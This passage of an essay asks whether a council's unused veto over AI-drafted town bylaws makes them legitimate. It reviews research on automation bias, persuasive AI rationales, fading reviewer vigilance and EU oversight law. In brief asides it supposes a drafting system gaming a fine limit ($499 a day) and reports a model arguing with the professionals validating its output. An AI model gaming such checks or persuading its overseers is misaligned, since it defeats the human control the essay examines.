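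*A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification* (van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues, 2015) reports five more studies with similar results. In a nationally representative sample of American employees, those who depended more on their job for money saw their supervisor as more legitimate. In two of the experiments, priming participants to feel powerless made them more likely to justify the social system, even when they had read explanations of inequality that challenged it. Priming experiments have often failed to replicate, so these two results deserve less weight than the survey of employees.

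Mazepus and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Fairness matters when responding to disasters*, tested the idea outside the United States and found the opposite. They gave 2,677 students in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia a short story about a flood in their region. In the high-dependence version, the flood had damaged the family's house and left the family short of food and other essentials. In the low-dependence version, the family had lost only a car that they used at weekends. The story also varied whether the government helped the student's family, listened to victims, and shared out aid fairly. Each student read one of the 16 versions and rated the government's legitimacy from 1 to 7.

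| What the story varied | Average rating when present | Average rating when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the government | 3.74 | 3.97 |
| Help for the student's own family | 4.08 | 3.63 |
| A hearing for the victims | 4.17 | 3.55 |
| Fair distribution of aid | 4.31 | 3.41 |

Dependence lowered the rating by 0.23 points, while fair distribution raised it by 0.90. The negative effect of dependence appeared in the Netherlands, Ukraine and Russia, but not in France or Poland. It appeared only when the government did not help the student's family.

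This is not an exact replication. The students only imagined being dependent, which may not motivate them as real dependence would, since they had no need to reassure themselves about a fictional government. Some may also have expected an insurer to pay for the car. But Mazepus and van Leeuwen point to other evidence against the theory, including an analysis of large surveys in which people with less income or education did not trust authorities more. *Trust as a mechanism of system justification* describes a money game experiment that found a more limited effect. Poorer players trusted richer players more than richer players trusted them, but only when the players saw the inequality as legitimate.

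The largest test concerns social status rather than dependence. *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* covered 12,788 people in 30 countries and found that those who placed themselves higher in society tended to see the system as more legitimate. Defenders of the theory can reply that the relevant disadvantage is a lack of power, meaning control over things people value, rather than a lack of prestige. So it remains plausible that real dependence on a particular authority sometimes makes it seem more legitimate, but the effect does not appear to be general.

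Either result is a problem for the clerk. If dependence makes people think better of an authority, the council may be content partly because it has no alternative to the system. If it makes them think worse of the authority, a dependent council may be unhappy but stay silent.

### Telling contentment from resignation

Telling people that they are not really content can be disrespectful. The philosopher Uma Narayan raised this objection about veiled women in a Sufi community in Delhi, whom outsiders often described as dupes of their culture. The women she discussed disliked some things about veiling and valued others, and they knew that refusing would have serious consequences. Narayan thought they were bargaining with the options they had, as most people do. A councillor who explains that she accepts mediocre drafts because the town saves money on lawyers deserves the same respect.

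This objection is much stronger when people have spoken. Someone who overrides a councillor's considered yes claims to know her mind better than she does. If she has been silent, asking her what she thinks involves no such claim, whereas the clerk who treats her silence as a yes attributes to her an opinion she has never expressed.

Asking the councillors would be a good start, especially if they could answer anonymously and compare the system with an alternative the town could afford. It would also help to know when they became satisfied. If their ratings rose as the drafts improved, they probably had good reason to like the drafts more. If the ratings rose soon after the town dismissed its lawyers, while outside lawyers saw no change in the drafts, adaptation would be a better explanation.

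The most informative test would be to make refusal bearable for a while. The town could hire two lawyers for a year and promise that they would replace any draft the council struck out within a month. If the council then struck out 30 drafts of a kind it had previously let through, much of its earlier silence was probably resignation. If it struck out none, that would suggest it had been content, provided the councillors had read the drafts and believed the offer. A year might not be long enough for people who had spent five years learning to expect nothing better, so it would help to show the councillors a few of the lawyers' replacements before the trial.

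## Whether the holder can judge what is put before them

Hiring two lawyers for a year would reveal little about what the council wants if the councillors could not follow the drafts. Whether the council can pass Hart's test with 33 drafts open at once depends on how much a councillor has to know and how well people generally review an AI system's work.

### What an informed silence requires

A councillor who lets a draft pass makes an informed choice only if she knows that a decision is open and that she can refuse, as Simmons's conditions already require. She must also know what the draft would do, whom it would affect, and what the alternatives are, including how well the old bylaw still works. She can be unaware of any one of these things while knowing the rest. A councillor might study a draft on street trading closely but mistake it for a consultation paper and not realise that she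 is deciding anything. Another might know the draft and the deadline but wrongly believe that a veto would leave the town with no trading rules.

Nobody can foresee everything a 40-page bylaw will do, so the standard has to be lower than complete understanding. Medical law has a workable one. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor must tell a patient about any risk that a reasonable person in her position would probably think significant, or that the doctor should realise this particular patient would think significant. The court added that bombarding patients with technical information or routinely demanding a signature does not meet this duty.

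By this standard, a councillor needs to know only the clauses that might have led her to object. The town sends her the full text of all 400 drafts, which includes those clauses, but somebody has to read 40 pages to find the one that matters.

### Sixteen thousand pages in 480 hours

If each councillor gives the job ten hours a week for 48 weeks, she has 480 hours a year. To read all 16,000 pages in that time, she would have to read 33 pages an hour, or about 280 words a minute at 500 words a page. In a 2019 review of 190 studies, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert put the average reading speed for English nonfiction at 238 words a minute, and bylaws are harder to read than most nonfiction. At 280 words a minute, she would spend 72 minutes on each draft and have no time left for anything else, including the old bylaw it replaces, which she also needs to read to know the alternative.

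The nine councillors together have 4,320 hours, so they could do much better by dividing the drafts.

| Councillors who read each draft | Hours each has per draft, doing nothing else | Hours each has per draft, with half their time on other council work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

One or two people could read each draft carefully, but a veto takes five votes, and five councillors could not all read every draft properly without giving up most of their other work. Most of the council therefore has to rely on somebody's account of the draft. A colleague could supply it, or the drafting system could write a two-page summary explaining why the draft is a good idea. Four hundred such summaries come to 800 pages a year, which anyone could manage, but councillors who relied on them would be judging the drafts largely by what the drafter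 had written about them.

### What written reasons do to a reviewer

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested how an AI system's reasons affect the people who check its recommendations. They worked with MIT Solve, which funds ventures with a social purpose, and had 72 experts and 156 volunteers from the wider community screen 48 real entries to a health equity competition. The screeners passed entries to the next round or failed them under two of three conditions, assigned at random: with no AI, with a bare recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale.

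Screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. The written reasons made no difference on objective criteria, but on subjective ones, where the screeners had to use their own judgment, they followed the model 12 points more often when it gave reasons. The experts were no more resistant than the volunteers, though "expert" here meant someone who worked with MIT Solve as an employee, sponsor or reviewer.

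Later versions of the study compare the decisions with independent experts' verdicts. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, reports that both groups with AI did better than people working alone, and that the reasons added nothing. According to the newest abstract, for a November 2026 talk hosted by the research group TECHNIS, only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. People who also saw reasons turned down many more good entries, because they followed the model's rejections instead of checking them. The versions differ on whether people given reasons did better than people with no help, but neither finds that the reasons improved judgment.

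People who saw a model's recommendation agreed with it about 75 percent of the time, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary. People who saw no recommendation made the same choice as the model 54 percent of the time, so the advice probably changed about one decision in five. This is some comfort to the clerk, because a high rate of agreement can come mostly from people who would have made the same choice without the recommendation.

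The experiment also differs from the town's case because the model's reasons had their strongest effect when they were for rejection, whereas the town's system always gives reasons for letting a draft through. The effect on a councillor's silence might therefore be smaller. Lane and colleagues' explanation, that fluent text takes the place of checking, could still apply, and a study with a different method supports it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they decided whether to accept AI suggestions for a rota. Participants liked having explanations, but looked at them instead of at the shift plan they were deciding on. They accepted about as many suggestions as before and were no more confident.

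Reasons can also lead a reviewer to overlook what only she knows, which is the main finding of *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025). A councillor may know that lorries use a certain lane at dawn, which no document records. If she reads a persuasive page on why the lane is quiet, she may not think to mention the lorries, although this is the sort of knowledge that makes a human check worth having.

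Not every explanation has these effects. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes researchers' argument that people skip explanations when reading them takes as much effort as doing the task. In their maze-solving experiments, explanations reduced overreliance on AI help when they made a wrong answer much easier to spot. By this reasoning, a list of every new fine and power of entry, with page numbers, would help the council more than a two-page case for a draft.

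### Clinicians who got bad advice

Medical trials show more clearly how people handle wrong advice, because the researchers know the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

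| Radiologists | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the best group got most of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Training people to use AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All the doctors had trained in using AI, and they could consult the chatbot or ignore it. Half of them got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3 percent, against 84.9 percent for doctors whose suggestions were all correct, according to a newsletter by Patel. Because both groups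 had AI help, the gap measures the harm of bad advice compared with good advice, not with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a simulation with 223 health professionals, correct advice greatly improved their chance of a correct decision, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

Some reviewers do catch the errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which lay people's accuracy fell by about 21 percent when a chatbot gave a wrong answer with a fluent explanation. Medical students' accuracy fell by less, and practising physicians' held steady. In a small breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that the more senior trainees were much less likely to be swayed.

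In *Bias in the loop*, people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task. Those who were sceptical of AI found more errors than those who liked it, and attitude predicted performance better than any demographic factor. Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks and found that screeners who engaged more with the model's rejections on objective criteria overrode them more often. These screeners may have clicked more because they were already suspicious, so this doesn't prove that engagement causes people to disagree.

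Long practice at the task itself seems to protect people best, but councillors are usually generalists. They may be experts on parking in their own ward, yet on drafting a fire code they are closer to the lay people in the Columbia study than to the physicians. To catch errors, a council would do well to give each kind of draft to the member who knows most about it, and to include at least one member who dislikes the system.

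### Rare errors and fading skills

Researchers who test reviewers have to plant many errors to have something to measure. The radiologists in Dratsch's study met a wrong suggestion in 12 of the last 40 cases. If one in 1,000 of the town's drafts is bad, a councillor would meet a bad one every two and a half years if she read every draft, and less than once every 20 years if she read only her one-ninth share.

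People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, much as airport staff look for weapons. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools. When only one in 100 did, they missed 30 percent. Motivation is a related problem. In Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that as AI systems become more reliable, organisations will find it harder and more expensive to get people to check them properly, because failures are rare and unpredictable. Improving the town's system would therefore produce better bylaws but make the councillors less attentive. Test drafts would help a little by giving them more errors to find.

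Approval has been measured on a much larger scale for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) points out that people who give an agent a goal also give it room to decide how to pursue it. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, normally asks for the user's approval before it runs a command or edits a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93 percent of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure is ambiguous in the same way as the town's record.

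Another Anthropic report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is more informative because it follows people as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. Programmers can do this because they usually find out within minutes that a program is broken, whereas people may not find out that a bylaw is bad until the town fines somebody.

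Reviewers who rely on a system for long enough may also lose the ability to do without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study was observational, and the doctors were also doing many more colonoscopies in the later period, so fatigue or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. In a smaller experiment at MIT, 67 people spent four weeks judging whether news items were real. Mansoor's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* reports that chatbots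 were useful for the task, but that relying on them too much may weaken people's ability to do it themselves.

The Polish doctors had a skill to begin with, but a councillor elected in the fourth year may never learn to recognise a bad draft, because she has never compared two drafts by different people or argued over a clause with the town's lawyers. By then her longer-serving colleagues may be out of practice. The council would then be better informed when it let early drafts pass than when it let later ones pass, even if it spent the same number of hours on both.

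### What EU law asks of human overseers

Lawmakers have mostly responded to AI by requiring a human check. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, set out what the original proposal expected of these people, and the final law keeps much the same list. They must be able to do the following:

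- understand what the system can and cannot do;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override it;
- stop the system.

The organisation that uses the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, they would probably not cover a system like the town's, because the list includes AI that helps judges interpret the law but not AI that helps councils write it. An older rule in EU data protection law, already in force, restricts decisions about individuals that have legal effects and that a machine makes alone. Laux notes the worry that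 having a person rubber-stamp the output could take a decision outside this rule, though regulators have insisted that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The data protection rule wouldn't help the resident much either, because a bylaw is a general rule and not a decision about one person.

In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto object that Article 14 presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in human overseers. They also think that humans are trusted in EU law partly because their failings are familiar, and that this trust could entrench bad practices and cause well-designed automation to be overlooked. Laux objects that the law requires effective oversight without explaining how to achieve it.

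The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, reviews the evidence in more detail in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It lists assumptions about human oversight that it considers false or too optimistic, several of which apply directly to the town.

The EDPS argues that if people accept an output mainly because the system produced it, the result is equivalent to automation, even if a person has the last word. It recommends that when reviewers rely heavily on a system, the system should be treated as if it were acting alone. On this approach, the town should add the safeguards it would want if there were no council.

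Another assumption is that people with the power to override a system will feel able to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers could change the result, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. The EDPS also doubts that explanations reliably help. In one of its examples, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and their accuracy dropped when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

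Even a reviewer with enough time and knowledge may have other priorities. The EDPS cites experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals were no more inclined to follow a system designed to be fair than a biased one, and tended to put their company's interests first. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found that some people would rather not know. Participants who reviewed loans, and whose bonus depended on repayment, asked for the AI's predictions but avoided explanations that might have revealed discrimination. A councillor who leaves a draft unopened because she suspects she would have to object to it has likewise chosen not to know. On Puryear's account, she has no good excuse for not knowing, so her silence might still bind her, but it is not evidence that she judged the draft acceptable.

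The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, freedom to act on it, and intentions that fit the role. The council has the means to intervene. Its access to the information is only formal, because it may read any of the material but could not read all of it.

### Trusting a process instead of understanding the result

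The clerk can reply that people validly consent to many things they cannot understand. Few patients could explain how an anaesthetic works, and hardly any passengers could check an aircraft's maintenance records. They rely on a proven process, with trained staff, inspections and penalties for carelessness. If consent required reading everything, nobody could consent to surgery. In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), the philosopher Onora O'Neill similarly argued that fully specific consent is impossible, and that patients need only be able to control how much information they receive and to withdraw their consent.

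This reply is right that a councillor with good grounds for trusting the drafting process doesn't have to understand how each clause of a bylaw achieves its purpose. She can leave the wording to others, but she still has to know what sort of bylaw it is and the worst it could do to people. Similarly, a patient can leave the choice of stitches to the surgeon, but she has to know that she will lose a leg. If a councillor doesn't know that a draft on food hygiene also lets officials close a business without a hearing, her trust in the process doesn't make up for that.

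She also needs grounds for her trust. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes experiments in which people solved logic puzzles with or without a chatbot. The researchers distinguish ordinary help from what they call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the machine's judgment as her own. Someone using a calculator is still doing her own reasoning. The line isn't always sharp, but a calculator is reassuring partly because anyone can test it on sums they already know. The town's system has five years of bylaws behind it, but five years without objections are poor grounds for trust if nobody was looking for faults.

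A further difficulty is that the council is part of the process the residents trust. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was involved. If the residents are relaxed about the bylaws because the council checks them, and the council is relaxed because the system has a good record, both may be relying on a check that does not exist.

### What a proof checker does, and what could do it for a bylaw

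Mathematics now has a process that can substitute for understanding a proof. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program in which people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule. The check doesn't require insight into why the proof works, and it is the same whether an AI system or a professor wrote the proof. Anyone who doubts the result can run the check again.

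In October 2026 the company Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, almost as much as the town's system writes in a year. The work also exposed errors in the published arguments that mathematicians had missed, though most were minor. People who haven't read the proof now have better grounds for relying on the theorem than when it depended on human readers. So the clerk is right that a reliable process can be worth more than a reader's understanding.

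But the checker only establishes that the proof proves the statement as written, so somebody still has to read the statement and its definitions and make sure they mean what people think they mean. That is much less to read than the whole proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic's agents formalised in September 2026, the statement takes one line: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2.

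Bylaws do not divide up in this way. A proof is only evidence for its theorem, so an ugly or roundabout step on page 9,000 harms no one. But people must obey the text of a bylaw, so a clause on page 37 can hurt somebody even if the bylaw achieves its stated purpose perfectly. There is also no agreed formal statement of what makes a bylaw good. Councillors who disagree about how quiet a street should be can't settle the matter by checking whether each step follows from the one before.

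Some requirements for a bylaw are precise enough for a machine to check, though. The council could require that no draft sets a fine above $500, creates a power to enter homes, contradicts state law or changes the veto. Programmers have done something like this for tax and benefit rules. Catala, a programming language for turning legislation into code, helped its designers find a bug in the French government's family benefits calculator. Tax and benefit rules suit a computer because they are mostly arithmetic. But deciding whether a clause about "reasonable inspection" creates a power to enter homes takes interpretation, and someone who translates the clause into formal terms can get it wrong.

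A second AI system could interpret each draft for the town by listing the people who would be worse off and the clauses responsible. This would probably catch many problems, but it is a much weaker guarantee than a kernel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. So the checker might well miss a harmful clause that the drafter had missed. The council should also be careful about letting the drafter argue with its critics. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes research in which a model tried to persuade professionals that it was right when they tried to validate its output.

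Laux proposes building distrust into the institutions, on the model of democratic government, so that people have good reasons for any trust they place in them. His principles include giving overseers limited terms, making them decide collectively and justify their decisions, and letting others challenge them in court. He also separates people who can change a decision before it takes effect from auditors who can only correct it afterwards. The town has only the first kind. Adding auditors who answered to the council and not to the supplier would bring the councillors closer to the position of a passenger, who is protected by inspectors who look for faults and would lose their jobs for hiding them.

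With these measures, some of the council's silence could be informed even when nobody had read the draft. For example, a councillor might know that a parking bylaw has passed the automatic checks, sets a fine of at most $50, grants no new powers, and comes from a process whose error rate the auditors have measured. She would then know roughly what she is letting through and how bad it could be, much like the patient who leaves the stitches to the surgeon.

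The council would still need to read any draft that failed a check or touched on something serious. If that were one draft in ten, it would have 40 drafts a year to read, or 1,600 pages. All nine members could spend six hours on each draft and still have half their time for other work. The council could adopt this system without any power to write bylaws, since it would be deciding only how to use its veto. But it would have to choose the checks itself and review them regularly, because a drafter that knew the fine limit was $500 could write a bylaw that charged $499 a day.

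## Legitimacy with and without consent

Suppose the town adopts these checks, and all nine councillors read a draft bylaw on street trading, discuss it and knowingly let it pass. By almost any test, they have consented to it. The clerk's fourth premise is that their consent makes the bylaw legitimate. If the town then fines the resident under this bylaw too, she could accept everything the clerk says about the council and still ask why that gives the town a right to her money.

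### Whom the council's consent binds

Consent normally binds only the person who gives it. Simmons allows an exception where one person has authorised another to act for them in the matter. That exception doesn't make an original contract between the founders of a state binding on later generations, because they were in no position to authorise anyone. A resident who voted for a winning councillor may have authorised her to consent to bylaws. The clerk needs some other argument for residents who voted against the councillor or were too young to vote.

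Even her own voters may have authorised less than the clerk supposes. If Ana asks a friend to decide which tradesmen to let into her house while she is away, she is relying on his judgment. Suppose he props the door open, meaning to throw out anyone unsuitable, and then falls asleep. It would be strange to say Ana had agreed to whoever walked in. The councillors did use their judgment on street trading, but probably not on most of the first 2,000 drafts.

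Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau had the same difficulty on a larger scale. If a government needs the consent of everyone it rules, a single refusal makes it illegitimate. They seem to avoid this by letting the majority bind the rest, which contradicts their own starting point. Simmons suggests a more charitable reading, in which the founders first agree unanimously to accept the majority's choice, and everyone born later consents by living there. But every government has residents, so counting residence as consent would make every government legitimate. Simmons thinks the three philosophers could instead have said that a government may be legitimate for some citizens and not for others, though he knows of none who did. On that view, the town might have a right to fine the resident's neighbour, who campaigned for the council, but not the resident herself.

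In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) try to define consent for a whole group by asking which options it should accept, given what each member prefers and finds acceptable. One of their rules protects minorities. If *s* of the *n* members all find an option unacceptable, they can block it when the options they all prefer to it make up more than a share 1 − *s*/*n* of all the options.

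With nine councillors and ten possible noise bylaws, three councillors can block any bylaw they find unacceptable if they all prefer the same seven others. But the town's council sees only one draft and the fallback. The fallback is therefore half of the options, and blocking the draft takes a group of *s* councillors where 1/2 is more than 1 − *s*/9. That group must have at least five members, which is the majority the council already needs. Under this rule, a minority's protection depends on having several options to compare, so the minority loses it when the drafter offers only one.

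This is a good reason to ask the drafting system for alternatives, but it doesn't answer the resident. Dong and colleagues note that readers may think of "approval" instead of "consent" throughout, and a rule about which options a group should approve doesn't explain why the chosen option binds someone who objects to it.

### What nobody can consent to

There are some things no one can validly consent to, and philosophers explain this in two ways. Locke held that a man cannot give a master power over his life because he has no such power himself. Others hold that people have certain rights but cannot give them away. Hobbes, for example, thought that nobody could give up the right to resist an attacker, because every voluntary act aims at some good for the person who does it.

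Simmons doubts that rights of the second kind exist. He thinks a theory that respects people's choices shouldn't forbid some choices for people's own good. He might sensibly sell his best friend his right of self-defence for $100, for example, knowing that the friend would never attack him. But this doesn't help the clerk, because even if the residents may give away any right they like, the council can't do it for them unless they have authorised it to. If state law lets officials enter homes only with a warrant, the council cannot waive that requirement by letting a draft pass.

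Rawls argues that consent to clearly unjust institutions never binds, because injustice is a kind of extortion. Simmons replies that an institution can treat other people unjustly without putting any pressure on the person who consents to it. A promise to a villain can bind, as long as it isn't a promise to help with the villainy. So a councillor might freely commit herself to an unfair drafting scheme and also have a duty to fight its unfairness, and she would have to decide whether the commitment or the duty mattered more.

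### Good government without consent

Pitkin (1966) argues in *Obligation and Consent—II* that people's obligations depend on the character of their government and not on anyone's consent. They must obey a government that is just and does what a government should, but they have no duty to obey a tyrannical one. On this view, the resident should instead have asked the clerk whether the town is well governed. The veto would be relevant as one feature of the government, since a working check on the drafter makes a town better governed.

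Simmons's earlier reply, that consent can be necessary without being sufficient, was mainly about how to read Locke. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, answers the view itself. He distinguishes a state's justification, which is that it is a good thing to have, from its legitimacy, which is its right to impose duties on a particular person and enforce them. A business may be honest, efficient and useful to its customers, but this gives it no right to provide its services to someone who never asked for them and then send a bill.

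The neighbouring town's bylaws may be better in every way, but its officials still can't cross the boundary and fine the resident. If governing well were enough to give a government authority, it is hard to see why that authority would stop at the boundary. Simmons makes the same argument about a general duty to promote justice, which would give people reason to support every just state but no special reason to obey their own.

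One answer is that she lives in this town and not the other. Simmons thinks that living there is not enough, because some residents get few of the benefits and take no part in the cooperation. Kant held instead that nobody can enjoy secure rights outside a state, so a person who refuses to join one wrongs the people nearby. Simmons objects that one peaceful person who stays out hardly threatens neighbours who already have a secure state.

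Kant's argument seems more convincing for some bylaws than for others. A resident who ignores the noise rules keeps her neighbours awake whether or not she has joined anything, but ignoring a rule about the colour of shop signs does them much less harm.

Simmons is probably right that being governed well differs from being governed rightfully. But hardly any existing government meets his standard, and a town whose councillors write every bylaw themselves doesn't meet it either. If legitimacy requires each person's consent, the resident has no special complaint about the drafting system. To tell whether the unused veto matters, we need an account of legitimacy that an ordinary town could satisfy.

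### Control held in reserve

Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, sorts theories of legitimacy by whether they justify a state's power by the benefits it provides, the merits of the people who run it, or the fact that it does not impose an independent will on its citizens. He prefers the third kind. On his view, citizens must share equally in control over the state, so that it acts on terms they impose, but they need not command it or each consent to it.

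Pettit gives an example of how a person can be stopped from doing something without being at anyone's mercy. Someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet and asks the friend to return it only at a day's notice. The friend may refuse him a drink tonight, but only because the drinker arranged it. Pettit (2024) writes in a lecture handout that citizens can exercise their control over government on "an active or standby basis". Elsewhere he has compared standby control to a cowboy who rides beside a herd and intervenes only if it leaves the trail. The cowboy controls where the cattle go even on a day when he never has to intervene.

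This is the best defence of the unused veto, because it does not depend on what the council thought about any particular draft. The cowboy doesn't consent to each step the cattle take. He is in control because if they strayed, these things would happen:

- He would notice.
- He would be able to turn them back.
- He would do it.

A cowboy who has fallen asleep fails the first test, one whose herd has grown to 10,000 fails the second, and one who no longer cares where the cattle go fails the third. In each case he does nothing, just as he did when he was in control.

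A record of zero vetoes therefore cannot settle whether the council has reserve control, but the share of bad drafts it catches comes close to measuring it. Ashford's council, which catches half of the bad drafts, has partial control, and Brookfield's, which catches one in 400, has almost none. If the clerk's town planted test drafts and its council caught 50 out of 60, the clerk could fairly claim that the council was in charge, even of bylaws that most members had only skimmed. (A feared veto can also work by making the drafter careful, but only while the drafter has some reason to fear it.)

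The fallback also limits this control. If a council is afraid to veto a fire code because that would leave no code in place, its only control over the code is that it would veto one worse than none.

Pettit, though, thinks the citizens must have the control, and so far nine councillors have it. Elections give the residents some control over the council. But a voter who wants to punish a councillor for letting a bad draft through has to know that the draft was bad and that she could have stopped it, and he can't learn either from 2,000 blank entries in the record.

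Pettit also thinks that citizens who object to a law of a legitimate state should contest it within the system, and that the state should therefore give them ways to do so. He does not think that legitimacy creates the duty to obey. Foreign residents have to obey a country's laws as much as citizens do, which suggests to him that the duty comes from the laws being fair and from people relying on them. So even if the town passed Pettit's test, the clerk would have shown only that the resident should fight the bylaw by appeal, protest or open disobedience, not by trying to overthrow the council. Her duty to obey the bylaw would depend largely on whether it was fair.

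### The Swiss referendum

Switzerland gives its citizens a reserve power of this kind. Opponents of a federal law passed by parliament can force a national referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures, a little under one percent of the electorate, within 100 days of the law's official publication. Eight of the 26 cantons can also demand a referendum. Voters can reject the law by simple majority but cannot amend it. If neither citizens nor cantons force a referendum in time, the law can take effect without one.

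Since this system began in 1874, opponents have forced a vote on roughly 7 percent of the laws open to challenge, and voters have rejected around two in five of those. About 93 percent of these laws have passed without a popular vote, and about 3 percent have been voted down. At the same rates, the town would have held 140 votes on its 2,000 drafts and rejected 56 of them.

Most of the five and a half million Swiss voters have probably never heard of most of the laws in the other 93 percent, so they fail Simmons's first condition and can't be said to have consented to them. The Swiss system still does well as a case of reserve control. It doesn't need most citizens to pay attention, because parties, unions and trade associations read the bills that affect them, and one determined group can start a challenge. The regular challenges are evidence that some people are watching and willing to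 act, which makes the silence about other laws more informative than the silence in the town.

The control is less equal than Pettit would want. Collecting 50,000 signatures takes money and organisation, so a law that slightly harms a large number of unorganised people is less likely to face a challenge than one that annoys organised groups such as farmers or landlords. More than a quarter of Switzerland's residents are not citizens and cannot sign. Women could not vote in federal referendums until 1971, so for almost a century only men could choose whether to challenge a law.

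Unlike the town's residents, Swiss voters have a parliament that has already debated and passed each law, so nobody relies on the people's silence alone. They also have far fewer than 400 laws a year to consider. The town could still borrow the idea. A similar threshold for its 15,000 voters would be about 135 signatures. If each draft stayed open for 100 days, about 110 would be open at once. No resident would read them all, but a market trader would only have to notice the one about market stalls. Residents would then hold a power themselves, instead of only sharing in one held by nine other people.

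### Refusals that do not count

David Estlund tries to explain authority without actual consent but keeps consent central to the explanation. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured after a plane crash and tells a passenger to do as she says. The passenger refuses. Estlund thinks it is wrong of him to refuse, and that he therefore has a duty to obey her just as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent. People already accept that consent can be void, for example because someone extorted it, and Estlund proposes that a refusal can also be void if it would be wrong to refuse.

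Wrongful refusals generally still count. If a man promises to lend his car and then wrongly refuses, nobody may take it. Estlund accepts that a wrongful refusal of sex does not give permission either, and he limits his idea to authority, the power to give someone duties. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan has objected that the idea adds little even there. The passenger already has a duty to help the injured, and the attendant is the one who can organise the help. Those facts seem to explain why he should do as she says, without any appeal to what he ought to have agreed to.

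Even if Estlund is right about normative consent, the council's unused veto adds nothing to the town's authority. If the town has no working fire code and the draft is sound, it might be wrong for the resident to refuse the town authority over fire safety, and she would then have to comply whether or not she consented. But she would have the same duty if the council had never had a veto. If it would not be wrong for her to refuse, normative consent gives the town no authority, and the council's silence doesn't supply it.

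She would also probably not be wrong to refuse this particular arrangement, since she could say that she would accept a council that votes on each bylaw or one that reads the drafts. Similarly, the passenger would have a better excuse if a doctor were standing next to the attendant and offering to take over.

### Hume's account and the appeal to results

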